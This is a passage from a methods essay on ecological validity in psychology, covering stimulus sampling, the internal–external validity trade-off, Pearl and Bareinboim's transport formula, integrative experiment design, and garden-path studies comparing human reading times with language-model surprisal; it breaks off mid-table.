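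In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks, instructions and everything else that a researcher holds fixed. One of his examples is verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a robber's face in words are then worse at recognising it. Some thirty laboratories repeated the experiment together, but they all used the same film of the same robber, so *m* in the formula was 1. They learned a great deal about the effect with that film, but rather little about whether it occurs with other faces.

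In the 1940s, Brunswik recognized that results can depend on the sample of stimuli as well as the sample of people. When 25 people rated photographs of 46 students, he calculated one standard error for generalizing to new judges and another for generalizing to new photographs. The standard error for photographs was about twice as large (0.09 against 0.04), although he calculated the two from slightly different averages.

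The formula applies equally to natural and artificial stimuli. A hundred invented sentences reduce the standard error as much as a hundred from a newspaper, but they support conclusions only about the kind of sentences experimenters invent. The statistical argument is therefore a reason for every experimenter to use more items, but it is a reason to use everyday items only when the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about everyday life.

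### Narrow samples of people

Brunswik gave psychologists too much credit for their sampling of people. Most of them tested whoever was available, usually students at their own university. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called these participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that they are often unusual even in basic perception. One example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with outward-splaying fins looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads. American students saw the lines as equal only when the line with arrowheads was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. Researchers discovered this by showing the same artificial drawing to people in many societies, so in this case the narrow sample misled psychologists more than the artificial task did.

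*Beyond the Lab* (Kaufhold, Borzello and colleagues, 2026) points out that narrow choices tend to come together. A laboratory that tests convenient participants usually also gives them a convenient task in a convenient room. The paper adds that moving the study outdoors does not make the participants more representative. A laboratory rat tested in a field will probably not attend to what a wild rat would. Wild orangutans, for instance, explore new objects much less than zoo orangutans do. Laboratory and wild fruit flies, by contrast, show no systematic differences in body size or stress tolerance, but the paper notes that researchers have made very few such comparisons in animals with more flexible behaviour.

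### Does isolating a process change it?

A researcher can use a thousand stimuli and still test every participant alone, pressing keys. Some critics think this arrangement changes the process under study. In the 1970s, Urie Bronfenbrenner complained that developmental psychologists mostly studied children for short periods in strange places with strange adults. His later cupcake experiment with Stephen Ceci showed the kind of change he had in mind.

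In the 2000s Alan Kingstone and his colleagues proposed "cognitive ethology", named after the branch of biology that studies animals in their habitats. They doubted that a process works the same way in every setting, and wanted researchers to observe what people do in natural situations before deciding what to study in the laboratory. Vigliocco, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological brain*, credit Kingstone with an early version of a research cycle that moves between traditional experiments, lifelike experiments and fully natural settings. They also describe brain-imaging research on how people think about other minds, in which volunteers for decades watched social scenes alone in a scanner. Later studies found that the brain regions involved respond to how engaged a person is with a partner, even when the task does not require considering the partner's thoughts.

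Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, give the most general version of the argument. Each situation a person meets can be plotted as a point in a space with an axis for every variable, such as light, movement, familiarity and tone of voice. The points occupy only a small part of the space, because the variables constrain one another. An experimenter who fixes some variables and makes others independent may end up studying an empty part of the space. The causal conclusion may be sound for those conditions, but people don't encounter them in everyday life.

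Advocates of sampling everyday conditions draw their main evidence from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to anaesthetised cats and found cells that respond to edges at particular angles. Researchers hoped to explain the rest of the area's behaviour by testing one feature after another. But later recordings showed that the cells' responses to natural scenes differ substantially from their responses to artificial patterns. The vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field guessed that researchers understood only 10 to 20 per cent of how the area works under normal conditions.

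Nastase and colleagues make a similar case about memory. In a common laboratory task, a participant sees an item, waits, and then picks the matching one. The task separates holding information in mind from perceiving it. But a person reading a story combines each new word with what came before, and brain areas at all levels seem to retain information while they process it. The distinction between a memory store and a processor may therefore come partly from the laboratory task.

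The evidence from vision is stronger than the argument about memory, because researchers compared natural and artificial stimuli in the same brain area. The contrast between matching items and reading stories shows that reading involves more than the matching task measures, but everyday life sometimes makes similar demands to the matching task, such as holding a phone number in mind while looking for a pen. Nastase and colleagues consider controlled experiments necessary for testing hypotheses, but they object to experimenters taking their hypotheses only from earlier experiments and never from the world. They also concede that variables remain correlated in natural materials, which may contain too few examples of anything rare.

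### Rich tasks with controls

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, compare the usual approach to studying the heart only in people who are lying down. The measurements would be precise and repeatable, but doctors would miss how the heart copes with running or fear. They collect cases in which a richer task changed the result:

- Asked in writing whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, 10 per cent of participants said yes. In virtual reality 65 per cent pushed him.
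- People remembered the objects in a simulated home better after searching for things there than after an instruction to memorise them.
- Mice need about 10,000 trials to learn a standard two-choice task, and then get only two thirds of the trials right. In a labyrinth with 63 junctions they learned an efficient route after about ten rewards.

The comparison of memory in the simulated home is fairly clean, because the setting and objects stayed the same. The other two comparisons changed several things at once. Mice are suited to running through tunnels, and finding a way to water is a different problem from learning an experimenter's arbitrary rule. The participants on the virtual footbridge knew that nobody would die. Their behaviour shows that the answer depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the dilemma, but 65 per cent may be no closer than 10 per cent to the proportion who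 would push a real man. Kaufhold and colleagues list assumptions that researchers should examine more closely, including the assumption that virtual environments faithfully stand in for real ones.

Carvalho and Lampinen want to keep simple experiments and add richer ones. They argue that researchers no longer have to choose between natural materials and control, because software can now alter one feature of a natural stimulus and leave the rest alone. In ordinary photographs, for example, shape and texture go together, since things shaped like cats have fur. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues used image processing to combine one object's shape with another's texture, and found that image-recognition networks relied on texture more than people did. The example supports the critics' wish for rich materials, but researchers who sampled only ordinary photographs would have missed this difference,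 because either strategy works on them.

Large AI models can also help make sense of old experiments. Researchers had argued for years about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for its role in memory, to pick the odd one out of several objects. Some found that damage to the region impaired people on "complex" objects, and others did not. Tyler Bonnen and his colleagues ran the original pictures through a vision network and found that people needed the region only when the network failed to find the odd one out. The two camps had apparently meant different things by "complex". Carvalho and Lampinen conclude that a good theory should combine a model that can perform the same natural tasks as people with a simpler explanation of why that model behaves as it does.

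Work from 2026 mostly continues in this direction, treating realism as something to vary and measure. People normally move their eyes, head and hands to get the information they want, but many experiments prevent this. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) recommends treating this freedom of movement as an experimental variable and comparing the same task with more and less of it. A mechanism that works in both conditions is more likely to work everywhere.

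Size constancy, the subject of Brunswik's study, shows why such comparisons are useful. *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages* (2025) compares objects with afterimages, the patches of colour that linger after a bright light. It finds that their apparent sizes change with distance in the same way in typical surroundings, but not in visually reduced ones. *Development of size constancy in children* (Kavšek, 2026) reviews 24 studies in which children matched a distant object to one of several nearby. Children of all ages underestimated the size of distant objects, and older children were more accurate, but the strength of these trends depended on details such as whether the experimenter showed the nearby objects together or one at a time.

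### Which reality to sample

Hammond reports two standard objections to representative design. The first is that nobody can sample situations. He thought recordings and simulations were already making such sampling easier, and phones have since made it much easier still. *From Players to Participants* (2026) describes projects in which large and varied groups play cognitive games at home or on the way to work. The second objection, from Mook, is that many experimenters do not want to generalise to everyday life. Hammond had no answer to that and admitted that the two sides were at an impasse.

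Defenders of the laboratory also reply that everyday studies have their own confounds. One project in *From Players to Participants* combined games with pollution data in Barcelona and found that people with more long-term exposure to nitrogen dioxide performed worse. But busy roads also bring noise and may have cheaper housing, so the correlation alone cannot establish that the gas was responsible. Vigliocco and colleagues, who favour research in real settings, accept that causes are hard to disentangle there. They also repeat John Kihlstrom's warning that a lifelike experiment can still contain demand characteristics that are absent from everyday life. For example, Brunswik's student knew she was taking part in a study of judgment every time his assistant stopped her.

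A harder problem is deciding which real-world conditions to sample. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment in which Austrian students compared pairs of American cities. One group saw cities drawn at random from those with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another from those with more than 400,000, so each sample represented the set it was drawn from. The first group got 72 per cent right and was 71 per cent confident, so it was not overconfident. The second got 62 per cent right and was 74 per cent confident. The students recognised more of the larger cities and felt surer of themselves, but recognising a name is less helpful when most of the names are familiar.

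Each of these groups had only ten students, but the same pattern appeared in four other groups whose pairs the experimenter had arranged. This pattern weakens the earlier evidence that overconfidence disappears when researchers sample fairly, since the result depends on where they draw the boundary of the set. Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest using sets with an obvious boundary, such as all the countries in Africa, or counting how often people come across each city in the news. They say they do not know how to find the right set in general, and that hardly any psychological theory specifies one.

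## The case that there is no general trade-off

Hoffrage and Hertwig could not say which set of cities a fair test of overconfidence should use. Other writers take this kind of difficulty as a sign that psychologists have been arguing about the wrong question. They point out that "the real world" is not a particular setting, so nobody can say in general whether a laboratory result holds there. Researchers can only ask whether a result holds in a stated target setting, such as ten-year-olds reading a science textbook at home. Tighter control might make that question easier to answer, make it harder, or make no difference. If so, there is no general trade-off between internal and external validity.

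### What "the real world" leaves out

Hammond defended Brunswik's representative design for decades, yet he calls the "real world" an absurd concept. He objects that people use the phrase instead of describing an environment. To claim that an experiment represents an environment, a researcher has to name the features that would change the result if they were left out.

His example is the rat maze. In the 1930s, psychologists who studied learning usually built mazes in which one path always led to a reward and the other never did. Brunswik thought animals seldom meet such certainty. In 1939 he published an experiment in which the paths differed in how often they led to a reward, and showed that this uncertainty affected the rats' learning. The rats were still in a laboratory maze, but Brunswik had made it more representative by changing one feature he had reason to think important.

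Holleman and colleagues apply Hammond's complaint to the two scales critics usually place experiments on, from artificial to natural and from simple to complex. Some researchers have proposed rating a study's stimuli, task and setting on these scales to judge its ecological validity, but nobody has defined units for them. One definition counts a situation as artificial if someone designed it for research. By that definition, a teacher's spelling test becomes artificial when a psychologist gives it. Other researchers count film clips and virtual reality as natural. Thorndike made the same complaint about Mills in 1899, writing that Mills found no concrete fault with the puzzle boxes and "simply names them unnatural".

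Complexity is no easier to measure. Vision researchers often show people a Gabor patch, a blurry disc of stripes that a short formula describes exactly. A photograph of zebras contains far more detail, but a participant recognises the zebras at once and may have no idea what the patch is. Which stimulus is simpler depends on whether one is describing the image, the participant's interpretation of it, or the brain's processing of it.

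These objections count against a general scale of artificiality, but they don't show that laboratory results carry over to other settings. They also don't answer critics who identify a specific difference between settings. For example, Ceci and Bronfenbrenner watched children wait for cupcakes in a familiar kitchen or an unfamiliar laboratory, and researchers can test whether familiarity matters.

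Holleman and colleagues recommend this sort of precision. They discuss a study of where two people look while baking a cake together. The bakers seldom looked at each other, and the researchers concluded that they could not generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that such interactions don't form a single category. They say researchers should first describe "cake-baking attention" and "waiting-room attention", then work out what the situations have in common. Taken literally, this could leave psychology with a separate theory for every situation. The more promising studies they cite vary one feature, such as whether two people can interact, and measure how their gaze changes.

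### A precondition that is also a rival

The trade-off itself has had less scrutiny than the word "real". In *Why a Trade-Off?*, Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010) take the claim to mean that a researcher who changes a given design to gain one kind of validity will lose some of the other. It can hardly mean that every experiment is strong in one kind and weak in the other, since some experiments are strong in both.

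Many writers on method also call internal validity a precondition of external validity. If background speech did not cause the students to forget their words, there is no effect to generalise. This is hard to reconcile with a trade-off, because a researcher cannot gain external validity by giving up the internal validity it depends on. By the same reasoning, a gain in internal validity should either increase external validity or leave it unchanged.

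The two ideas are easier to reconcile if internal validity comes in degrees. A study might need enough of it to make a causal claim credible, and each safeguard beyond that could narrow the conditions under which the claim is tested. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller note that researchers have not agreed on whether internal validity is a matter of degree, so the argument shows that the concept is unclear more than that the two ideas contradict each other.

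They have a stronger argument against the usual explanation of the trade-off, that control makes experiments artificial. "Artificial" might mean that people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. That harms internal validity as well, so the researcher gains nothing in exchange. It might also mean that the task is a poor measure of what it is meant to capture, as when economists use the tokens a player puts into a shared pot to measure willingness to cooperate. That is a failure of construct validity, and it doesn't improve internal validity either.

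Or the word might refer to a particular procedure, such as keeping players anonymous, as experimental economists often do. Friends may play differently from strangers, and the experiment leaves that gap because it fixes acquaintance at one level. Testing only close friends would leave just as large a gap, although a game among friends is arguably less artificial. The experimenter can also vary acquaintance and assign pairs at random. Similarly, a researcher studying background speech could use twenty recordings in three rooms without reducing internal validity, as long as a coin toss still decided whether each student heard speech.

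A field experiment is not necessarily less artificial than a laboratory one. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller imagine researchers introducing money into a remote community that has never used it, and compare this with paying people in a laboratory to solve simple sums. The people in the laboratory would probably find their situation much less strange.

### A fine for late parents

Their main example is a field experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. It tested the common assumption that fining a behaviour makes it less frequent. In the fifth week of a twenty-week study, managers at six of ten day-care centres in Haifa introduced a fine for parents who collected their children ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. More parents then came late at the six centres with a fine, and lateness stayed high there after the fine ended in the seventeenth week.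 Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late, and that the fine gave lateness a known price.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller disagree with both parts of the usual view, which is that this experiment should have strong external validity and weak internal validity because it took place in the field. They argue that the researchers needed the field to manipulate what they wanted to study, because the vague understanding between parents and staff would have been hard to recreate in a laboratory. The realistic setting also did not make the result general. The experiment covered one city, one size of fine and a group of hurried parents, any of which might have affected the result, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves warned against generalising too freely.

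The setting created one problem for internal validity, because parents might have heard that other centres had no fine and come late in protest. With more money, the researchers could have avoided this by using one centre in each of several similar cities. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller add that repeating the experiment elsewhere, with variations, would help with doubts about both the cause and generality.

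The example refutes a rule that internal and external validity always trade off. The point about repetition is weaker, because Jiménez-Buedo and Miller had defined the trade-off in terms of changes to a given design, whereas repeating an experiment requires the resources for another one.

Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* argues that the trade-off is false in the senses that matter most, and that both kinds rise or fall together when researchers concentrate on the underlying theory. In a later article, Jiménez-Buedo and a colleague blame the division into internal and external validity itself, because it leaves out construct validity, one of Cook and Campbell's four kinds.

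### Limits of money, time and noise

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller discuss the practical version of the trade-off only in a footnote. Shadish and his co-authors point out that researchers with limited resources always have to choose. For instance, random assignment strengthens internal validity, but the organisations that permit it are probably less typical than those that allow only observation. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller call such reasons pragmatic "in the least thrilling sense of the term", but these reasons constrain nearly every study.

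Suppose a researcher can test 400 participants, and that testing them all in one quiet room would measure an effect with a standard error of 4 milliseconds. If the researcher instead tests 100 in each of four settings, the standard error within each setting doubles to 8 milliseconds, and the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 11 milliseconds. The researcher could then easily fail to detect that the effect is 10 milliseconds larger at home than in the laboratory.

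If the standard deviation of reading times is twice as large in a busy living room as in a quiet booth, the researcher needs four times as many people in the living room to achieve the same precision. Chance still assigns people to conditions in both settings, so internal validity in the strict sense survives. The noise reduces precision, which belongs to statistical conclusion validity. Realism and precision do conflict here, but the size of the conflict depends on the budget and on how much variation is acceptable in the measurements.

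### Moving an effect to a stated target

Once researchers have named a target setting, they still have to predict what will happen there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that writers since Campbell have mostly listed threats to generalisation and rarely stated the assumptions that would justify it. They say researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing a threat looks prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism.

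Pearl and Bareinboim use causal diagrams to derive formulas for transferring a result from one population to another. The simplest is:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

For an experiment on misleading sentences, the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the condition, either a plain or a misleading sentence, and y is the outcome, here the reading time.
- do(x) means that the experimenter sets the condition, so readers do not choose their own sentences.
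- z is a characteristic that may change the effect, such as whether someone is a skilled reader.
- P refers to probabilities in the population studied, and P* to probabilities in the target population.
- P(y|do(x), z) is the probability of each reading time in the study, for readers of type z in condition x.
- P*(z) is the proportion of people in the target population who are of type z.
- Σz means adding up the results for every type of reader.

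So the researcher takes the experimental result for each type of person and weights it by how common that type is in the target population. A survey of reading skill there would be enough to find the weights, without repeating the experiment. The same weights work for average reading times, and so for the difference between two averages.

In this invented example, misleading sentences slow skilled readers by 60 milliseconds and other readers by 20:

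| Readers | Plain sentence | Misleading sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 400 ms | 460 ms | 60 ms |
| Others | 600 ms | 620 ms | 20 ms |
| Study sample, 90% skilled | 420 ms | 476 ms | 56 ms |
| Target population, 40% skilled | 520 ms | 556 ms | 36 ms |

The study's average effect is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 milliseconds, while the average effect in the target is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 milliseconds. A researcher who reported only the first figure would overestimate the effect in the target by more than half, even though the experiment had no flaw.

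The calculation assumes that the experiment is internally valid for each type of reader and includes every type found in the target, since a study of skilled readers alone would supply no figure for the others. Most importantly, it assumes that readers of the same type respond in the same way in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim represent this assumption in a "selection diagram", which marks each mechanism that may differ between the populations. The formula applies if none of the marked differences can affect reading times except through z.

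Finally, the condition must not change z. Suppose z were how often readers look back at earlier words. Misleading sentences would make people look back more, so the researcher would need to know how often readers in the target population look back in each condition. The proportions from an ordinary survey would give the wrong weights.

If these assumptions hold, a sample does not have to resemble the target, but it does need enough people of each type. In the example, a sample of 100 would include only ten less skilled readers, and the estimate for those ten would receive 60 per cent of the weight in the target. *From Experiments to Policy Insights*, a tutorial for psychologists published in a methods journal in 2025, teaches related methods with data from a real intervention study.

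### When the relevant characteristic is unknown

Now suppose the researcher doesn't know that reading skill matters. The effect in the study is 56 milliseconds, so the researcher expects 56 in the target population, where the true effect is 36. Reweighting by an irrelevant characteristic, such as handedness, would leave the prediction at 56. The true effect in a new population could be anywhere from 20 to 60 milliseconds, depending on the mix of readers, and the researcher would not know even that range.

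Measuring something related to skill, such as vocabulary, may not help much. Suppose 80 per cent of readers in the study have high vocabulary scores and slow down by 58 milliseconds on average, while the rest slow down by 48. In the target only 30 per cent score high, so the formula predicts 0.3 × 58 + 0.7 × 48 = 51 milliseconds, still far above 36. The prediction fails because most low scorers in the study were skilled readers, whereas most low scorers in the target are not.

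Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. The treatment's effect varies with age, but the researchers have measured only language proficiency, which is related to age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers become proficient at a younger age, the average result transfers without correction. If New Yorkers are older, it may need correcting. The data on proficiency can look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on such background knowledge.

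Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, doubted that psychologists would ever know enough about the conditions an effect depends on. In 1957 he urged them to study how the effect of a treatment depends on the person who receives it. By 1975 he was discouraged, because dependencies found in one study often failed to reappear in the next and seemed to depend on further conditions. For example, reading skill might matter only when sentences are long, and then only when readers are tired. Cronbach compared the search for such interactions to entering a hall of mirrors.

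He also warned that generalisations become less accurate over time. By the 1950s, social class differences in parenting were often the reverse of those reported in the 1930s. He recommended treating any generalisation as a working hypothesis to check against local conditions.

Cronbach's warning supports the demand for a stated target, but it also casts doubt on whether researchers can calculate what will happen there. The problem is more serious for some effects than for others. Pearl and Bareinboim assume the worst case, in which any variable might change the effect, and note that researchers can transfer results with less information if they have reason to rule out some interactions.

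### Twenty questions and the design space

Researchers can also look for interactions on purpose, by varying many conditions in one study. The best-known argument for doing so starts from a complaint by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research who also studied human problem-solving. In 1973 he compared psychology to twenty questions, a game in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Psychologists asked, for instance, whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once, the issue behind Sternberg's digit task. Newell admired each of the papers he had been reading by leading experimenters, but he doubted that they would add up to anything, even after thirty more years and another 300 papers of the same quality.

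In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) think little has changed. An experimenter varies the one or two things a theory mentions and fixes everything else, often without recording why. When two laboratories get different results, nobody can tell whether the results conflict or the laboratories used different conditions. Pooling the studies afterwards cannot fully solve this, because nobody designed them to be comparable.

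They propose "integrative experiment design". Researchers list every feature that might matter, such as the type of task, the time allowed and the participants' abilities. Each feature is a dimension of a "design space", and each possible experiment is a point in it. The researchers sample points from across the space, fit a model to the results and use it to predict the results of new experiments. They then run those experiments and improve the model where its predictions were wrong.

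D features with two settings each allow 2^D possible experiments, which is 256 for eight features and over a billion for thirty. Researchers therefore run only a sample, often using the model to select the experiments that would be most informative.

One experiment found that a cue people could not consciously see could lead them to favour speed over accuracy, or the reverse. Beth Baribault and her colleagues later randomly varied 16 features of that experiment, including the colour of the cue, in nearly 5,000 very small experiments. The cues had an effect only under conditions that made them visible. Repeating the experiment with its original settings could not have revealed this pattern.

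Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, applied the approach to cooperation. In a public goods game, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. Some versions let players pay to punish others. The researchers varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Depending on the features, punishment raised the group's welfare by as much as 43 per cent or lowered it by as much as 44 per cent. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where part of the work was done, describes the patterns as complex but stable enough to learn from.

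The study averaged only about twenty people per condition, so the researchers gave up precision within each condition to learn how the effect varies across them. The results also suggest that the question of whether punishment works "in the real world" is badly posed.

In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) reply that Brunswik had already offered a better alternative. A design space built from past experiments may consist largely of situations that people rarely meet or that could not exist. For example, Almaatouq and colleagues praise a study of decisions about more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, but those pairs did not come from the risky choices that people face in life. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues would start from a representative sample of situations, separate the effects of different variables when analysing the data, and supplement this with experiments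 that alter the environment.

Their objection is fair if the aim is to predict an average effect in everyday life. But when two variables always occur together in a natural sample, no analysis can separate them. The two approaches also supply different parts of Pearl and Bareinboim's formula. An integrative experiment estimates how the effect changes with z, and representative sampling estimates how common each value of z is in the target. A researcher who wants to predict a result in a particular setting needs both.

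Neither approach guarantees that anyone has thought of the right z. Almaatouq and colleagues partly address this by noting that if two experiments at the same point in the design space give different results, some important dimension is probably missing. They also estimate that one integrative experiment costing about $2 million could replace decades of separate studies costing tens of millions. That seems optimistic, because researchers often discover which dimensions to include by running the separate studies.

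In a commentary, Musslick and his co-authors raise the related worry that a large investment in mapping one task could discourage psychologists from inventing better ones. In many areas, psychologists still disagree about which tasks capture the process they want to study. Even a complete map of the public goods game would not show whether contributing tokens to a pot is a good measure of cooperation.

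## Can natural text replace constructed sentences? Evidence from garden-path research

Advocates of natural materials concede that these may contain too few examples of anything rare, and research on reading shows how much this can matter. The simple theory that readers slow down at words they did not expect predicts word-by-word reading times well for ordinary stories and news articles, but it fails badly on garden-path sentences, which are rare in ordinary text.

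Psychologists disagree about what this failure means. The constructed sentences may have revealed a mental process that is hard to detect with natural text, or they may have put readers in a situation they seldom face. The disagreement also raises the practical question of whether enough natural text would eventually have shown the same thing.

### One sentence, word by word

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) compared the sentence "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" with a control that was identical except for a comma after "attacked".

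| Words | Without the comma | With the comma |
|---|---|---|
| When the girl | An opening clause begins | An opening clause begins |
| attacked | She may have attacked something, or the clause may end here | The clause ends here |
| the lamb | Most readers assume she attacked the lamb | The lamb must begin the main clause |
| remained | This verb needs a subject, and the reader has already used the lamb as an object | The lamb is the subject |
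| relatively calm | Many readers are still sorting out the sentence | Nothing unusual happens |

The garden-path effect is the extra time that people spend on "remained" and the next few words when the comma is missing. Those words are identical in both versions, so their length and frequency cannot explain the difference. The comma itself might, if readers simply pause at commas and then go faster. That explanation cannot cover the two other types of sentence that Huang and colleagues used, whose controls contain extra words instead of a comma:

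- In "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", readers first think that the girl found a lamb. The control has "that" after "found".
- In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", readers first think that she fed a lamb, but someone fed lamb to her. The control has "who was" before "fed".

Most of the evidence comes from self-paced reading, in which participants press a key to reveal each word while dashes hide the others. The computer records the time between presses. The method is inexpensive and works online, but nobody normally reads this way, and participants cannot look back at earlier words. They also press the key slightly before they have fully understood a word, so a difficult word often slows the response to the next one, an effect researchers call spillover.

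In eye tracking, participants see the whole sentence and read it as they like while a camera follows one eye. The eye rests on a word, jumps to another, and sometimes jumps back. The recording lets researchers separate the time a reader first spends on a word from the time spent rereading.

### Reanalysis or predictability

In 1970 the psychologist Thomas Bever drew attention to the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Many people think it is ungrammatical until they see "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". In 1982 Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner recorded people's eye movements as they read ambiguous sentences and found that readers had trouble around the point where their first interpretation no longer fit.

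The traditional explanation is that readers build one structure, or a few, as the words come in. When a word fits none of them, they have to go back and build another, which takes time. Psychologists call this second stage reanalysis.

In the 2000s John Hale and Roger Levy developed surprisal theory, a one-stage alternative. Readers keep every possible structure in mind and give each a probability. Each new word shifts those probabilities, and larger shifts take longer to process. Without the comma, readers slow down at "remained" because it is very unlikely there, just as they would at "giraffe" in a weather forecast.

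Surprisal theory is attractive because readers slow down at unlikely words in all kinds of sentences. If the unlikeliness of words explains garden-path effects too, psychologists don't need to propose a separate repair process.

### From probabilities to milliseconds

The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of its probability given the words before it, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Surprisal theory holds that each bit adds the same number of milliseconds to the word's reading time.

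Suppose that after "When the girl attacked the lamb", a reader gives a 98 per cent chance that the girl attacked the lamb and a 2 per cent chance that "the lamb" starts a new clause. "Remained" is impossible under the first structure and has, say, a 5 per cent chance under the second. Its probability is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, a surprisal of about 10 bits. With a comma after "attacked", the reader is certain of the second structure, so the probability is 0.05, or 4.3 bits. The difference is 5.6 bits. At 4 milliseconds per bit, which Levy and Nathaniel Smith had estimated from self-paced reading, the garden-path effect should be about 23 milliseconds.

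An earlier laboratory study found an effect of 70 milliseconds for sentences of this kind. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) point out in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* that, at 4 milliseconds per bit, an effect this large would require a difference of 70 ÷ 4 = 17.5 bits. The critical word would have to be 2^17.5, or about 185,000, times less likely in the garden-path sentence than in its control. In the invented example, the reader would have to give the correct structure a chance of only one in 185,000.

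Researchers used to estimate such probabilities by asking people to guess the next word, but measuring one this small might take millions of volunteers. Language models give a probability for every possible next word. Researchers use them here to measure those probabilities, and how well the models interpret garden-path sentences is a separate question.

### Why natural text favoured the simpler theory

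Surprisal from language models predicts reading times on natural text well in several languages, often better than people's guesses about the next word. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the internal states of language models accounted for up to 80 per cent of the explainable variation in reading times. Someone with only this evidence could reasonably conclude that prediction explains most of how people understand sentences.

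But the theories differ mainly in their predictions for sentences that are rare in natural text. Three widely used collections of natural reading times have 485, 449 and 361 sentences. If, say, one sentence in 2,000 leads readers down a garden path, all three together would probably contain one or none. Researchers would need about 48,000 sentences to find 24, the number Huang and colleagues wrote for each type. Even then, a slowdown of 200 milliseconds on one word in 40,000 adds only 0.005 milliseconds to the average reading time per word. A theory could predict none of these slowdowns and still fit the whole collection almost perfectly.

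A larger collection of natural text would also lack the necessary controls. A naturally occurring garden-path sentence differs from the sentences around it in topic, length and vocabulary, and there is no otherwise identical version with a comma to compare it with.

Natural text does provide some evidence about this. In some studies of it, measures of sentence structure improved predictions of reading times beyond surprisal alone. These results suggest that the theory is missing something, but they don't show how much.

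### How far the predictions fall short

Van Schijndel and Linzen tested surprisal theory with a method that later studies have copied. Participants in garden-path experiments also read ordinary sentences, called fillers. Van Schijndel and Linzen used the fillers to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, which came to about 2. They then multiplied this number by the surprisal of the critical words in the garden-path sentences. If the theory is right, the same conversion should work for both kinds of sentence.

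Van Schijndel and Linzen's language models correctly predicted that people would slow down, but the predicted slowdown was far too small. One possible reason was that the first model was trained on Wikipedia, where long and complicated sentences are common, so garden-path sentences might have been less unexpected for it than for most people. The researchers therefore trained a second model on soap opera dialogue, whose sentences average nine words, compared with 27 in the Wikipedia text. The slowdown predicted by this model was about as small as the first model's.

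The models also got the order of difficulty wrong, predicting more for the sentences that lacked "that" than for those that lacked a comma. This is worse for the theory than the small size of the predictions, because a higher estimate of the milliseconds per bit could make the predictions larger, but no single estimate would correct their order.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 participants, all of whom read every type of sentence. The table shows the effects measured in people in both datasets.

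| Missing from the sentence | Data used by van Schijndel and Linzen (average of three words) | Huang and colleagues (word after the critical word) |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | 15 ms | 64 ms |
| Comma | 28 ms | 150 ms |
| "who was" | 22 ms | 202 ms |

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified version of the calculation for the hardest type. Removing "who was" raised the total surprisal of the critical word and the two after it by about 4 bits, as measured with the language model GPT-2. At 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds, but readers slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds.

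With so many participants, Huang and colleagues could also measure the effect for each sentence separately. Leaving out the comma slowed readers by 59 milliseconds in one sentence and 258 in another. Leaving out "that" had a clear effect in only about two thirds of the sentences. An experimenter who used only a handful of sentences could have reported a much larger or smaller effect depending on which ones they picked, a problem Brunswik and Clark warned about.

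Many participants also seem never to have recovered from the mistake. After the sentence about the girl and her dinner, the experimenters asked, "Did the girl feed the lamb?" People answered questions of this type correctly only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some may have understood the sentence but still thought the girl had probably fed the lamb at some point.

### Reading forward and going back

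Self-paced reading cannot show what people do with the extra time. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they read the same sentences, and analysed the records of 368 participants. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, from models of many sizes and designs, in case earlier researchers had picked the wrong model.

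They split the readings of each word by where the eye went next. When it moved forward, they counted only the time spent on the word itself, an early measure of difficulty. When it moved back, they also counted the time spent rereading until the eye got past the word, a late measure. The table gives the garden-path effects at the critical word, averaged over the three sentence types.

| Measure | People | Largest prediction from any model family |
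|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word when the eye then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
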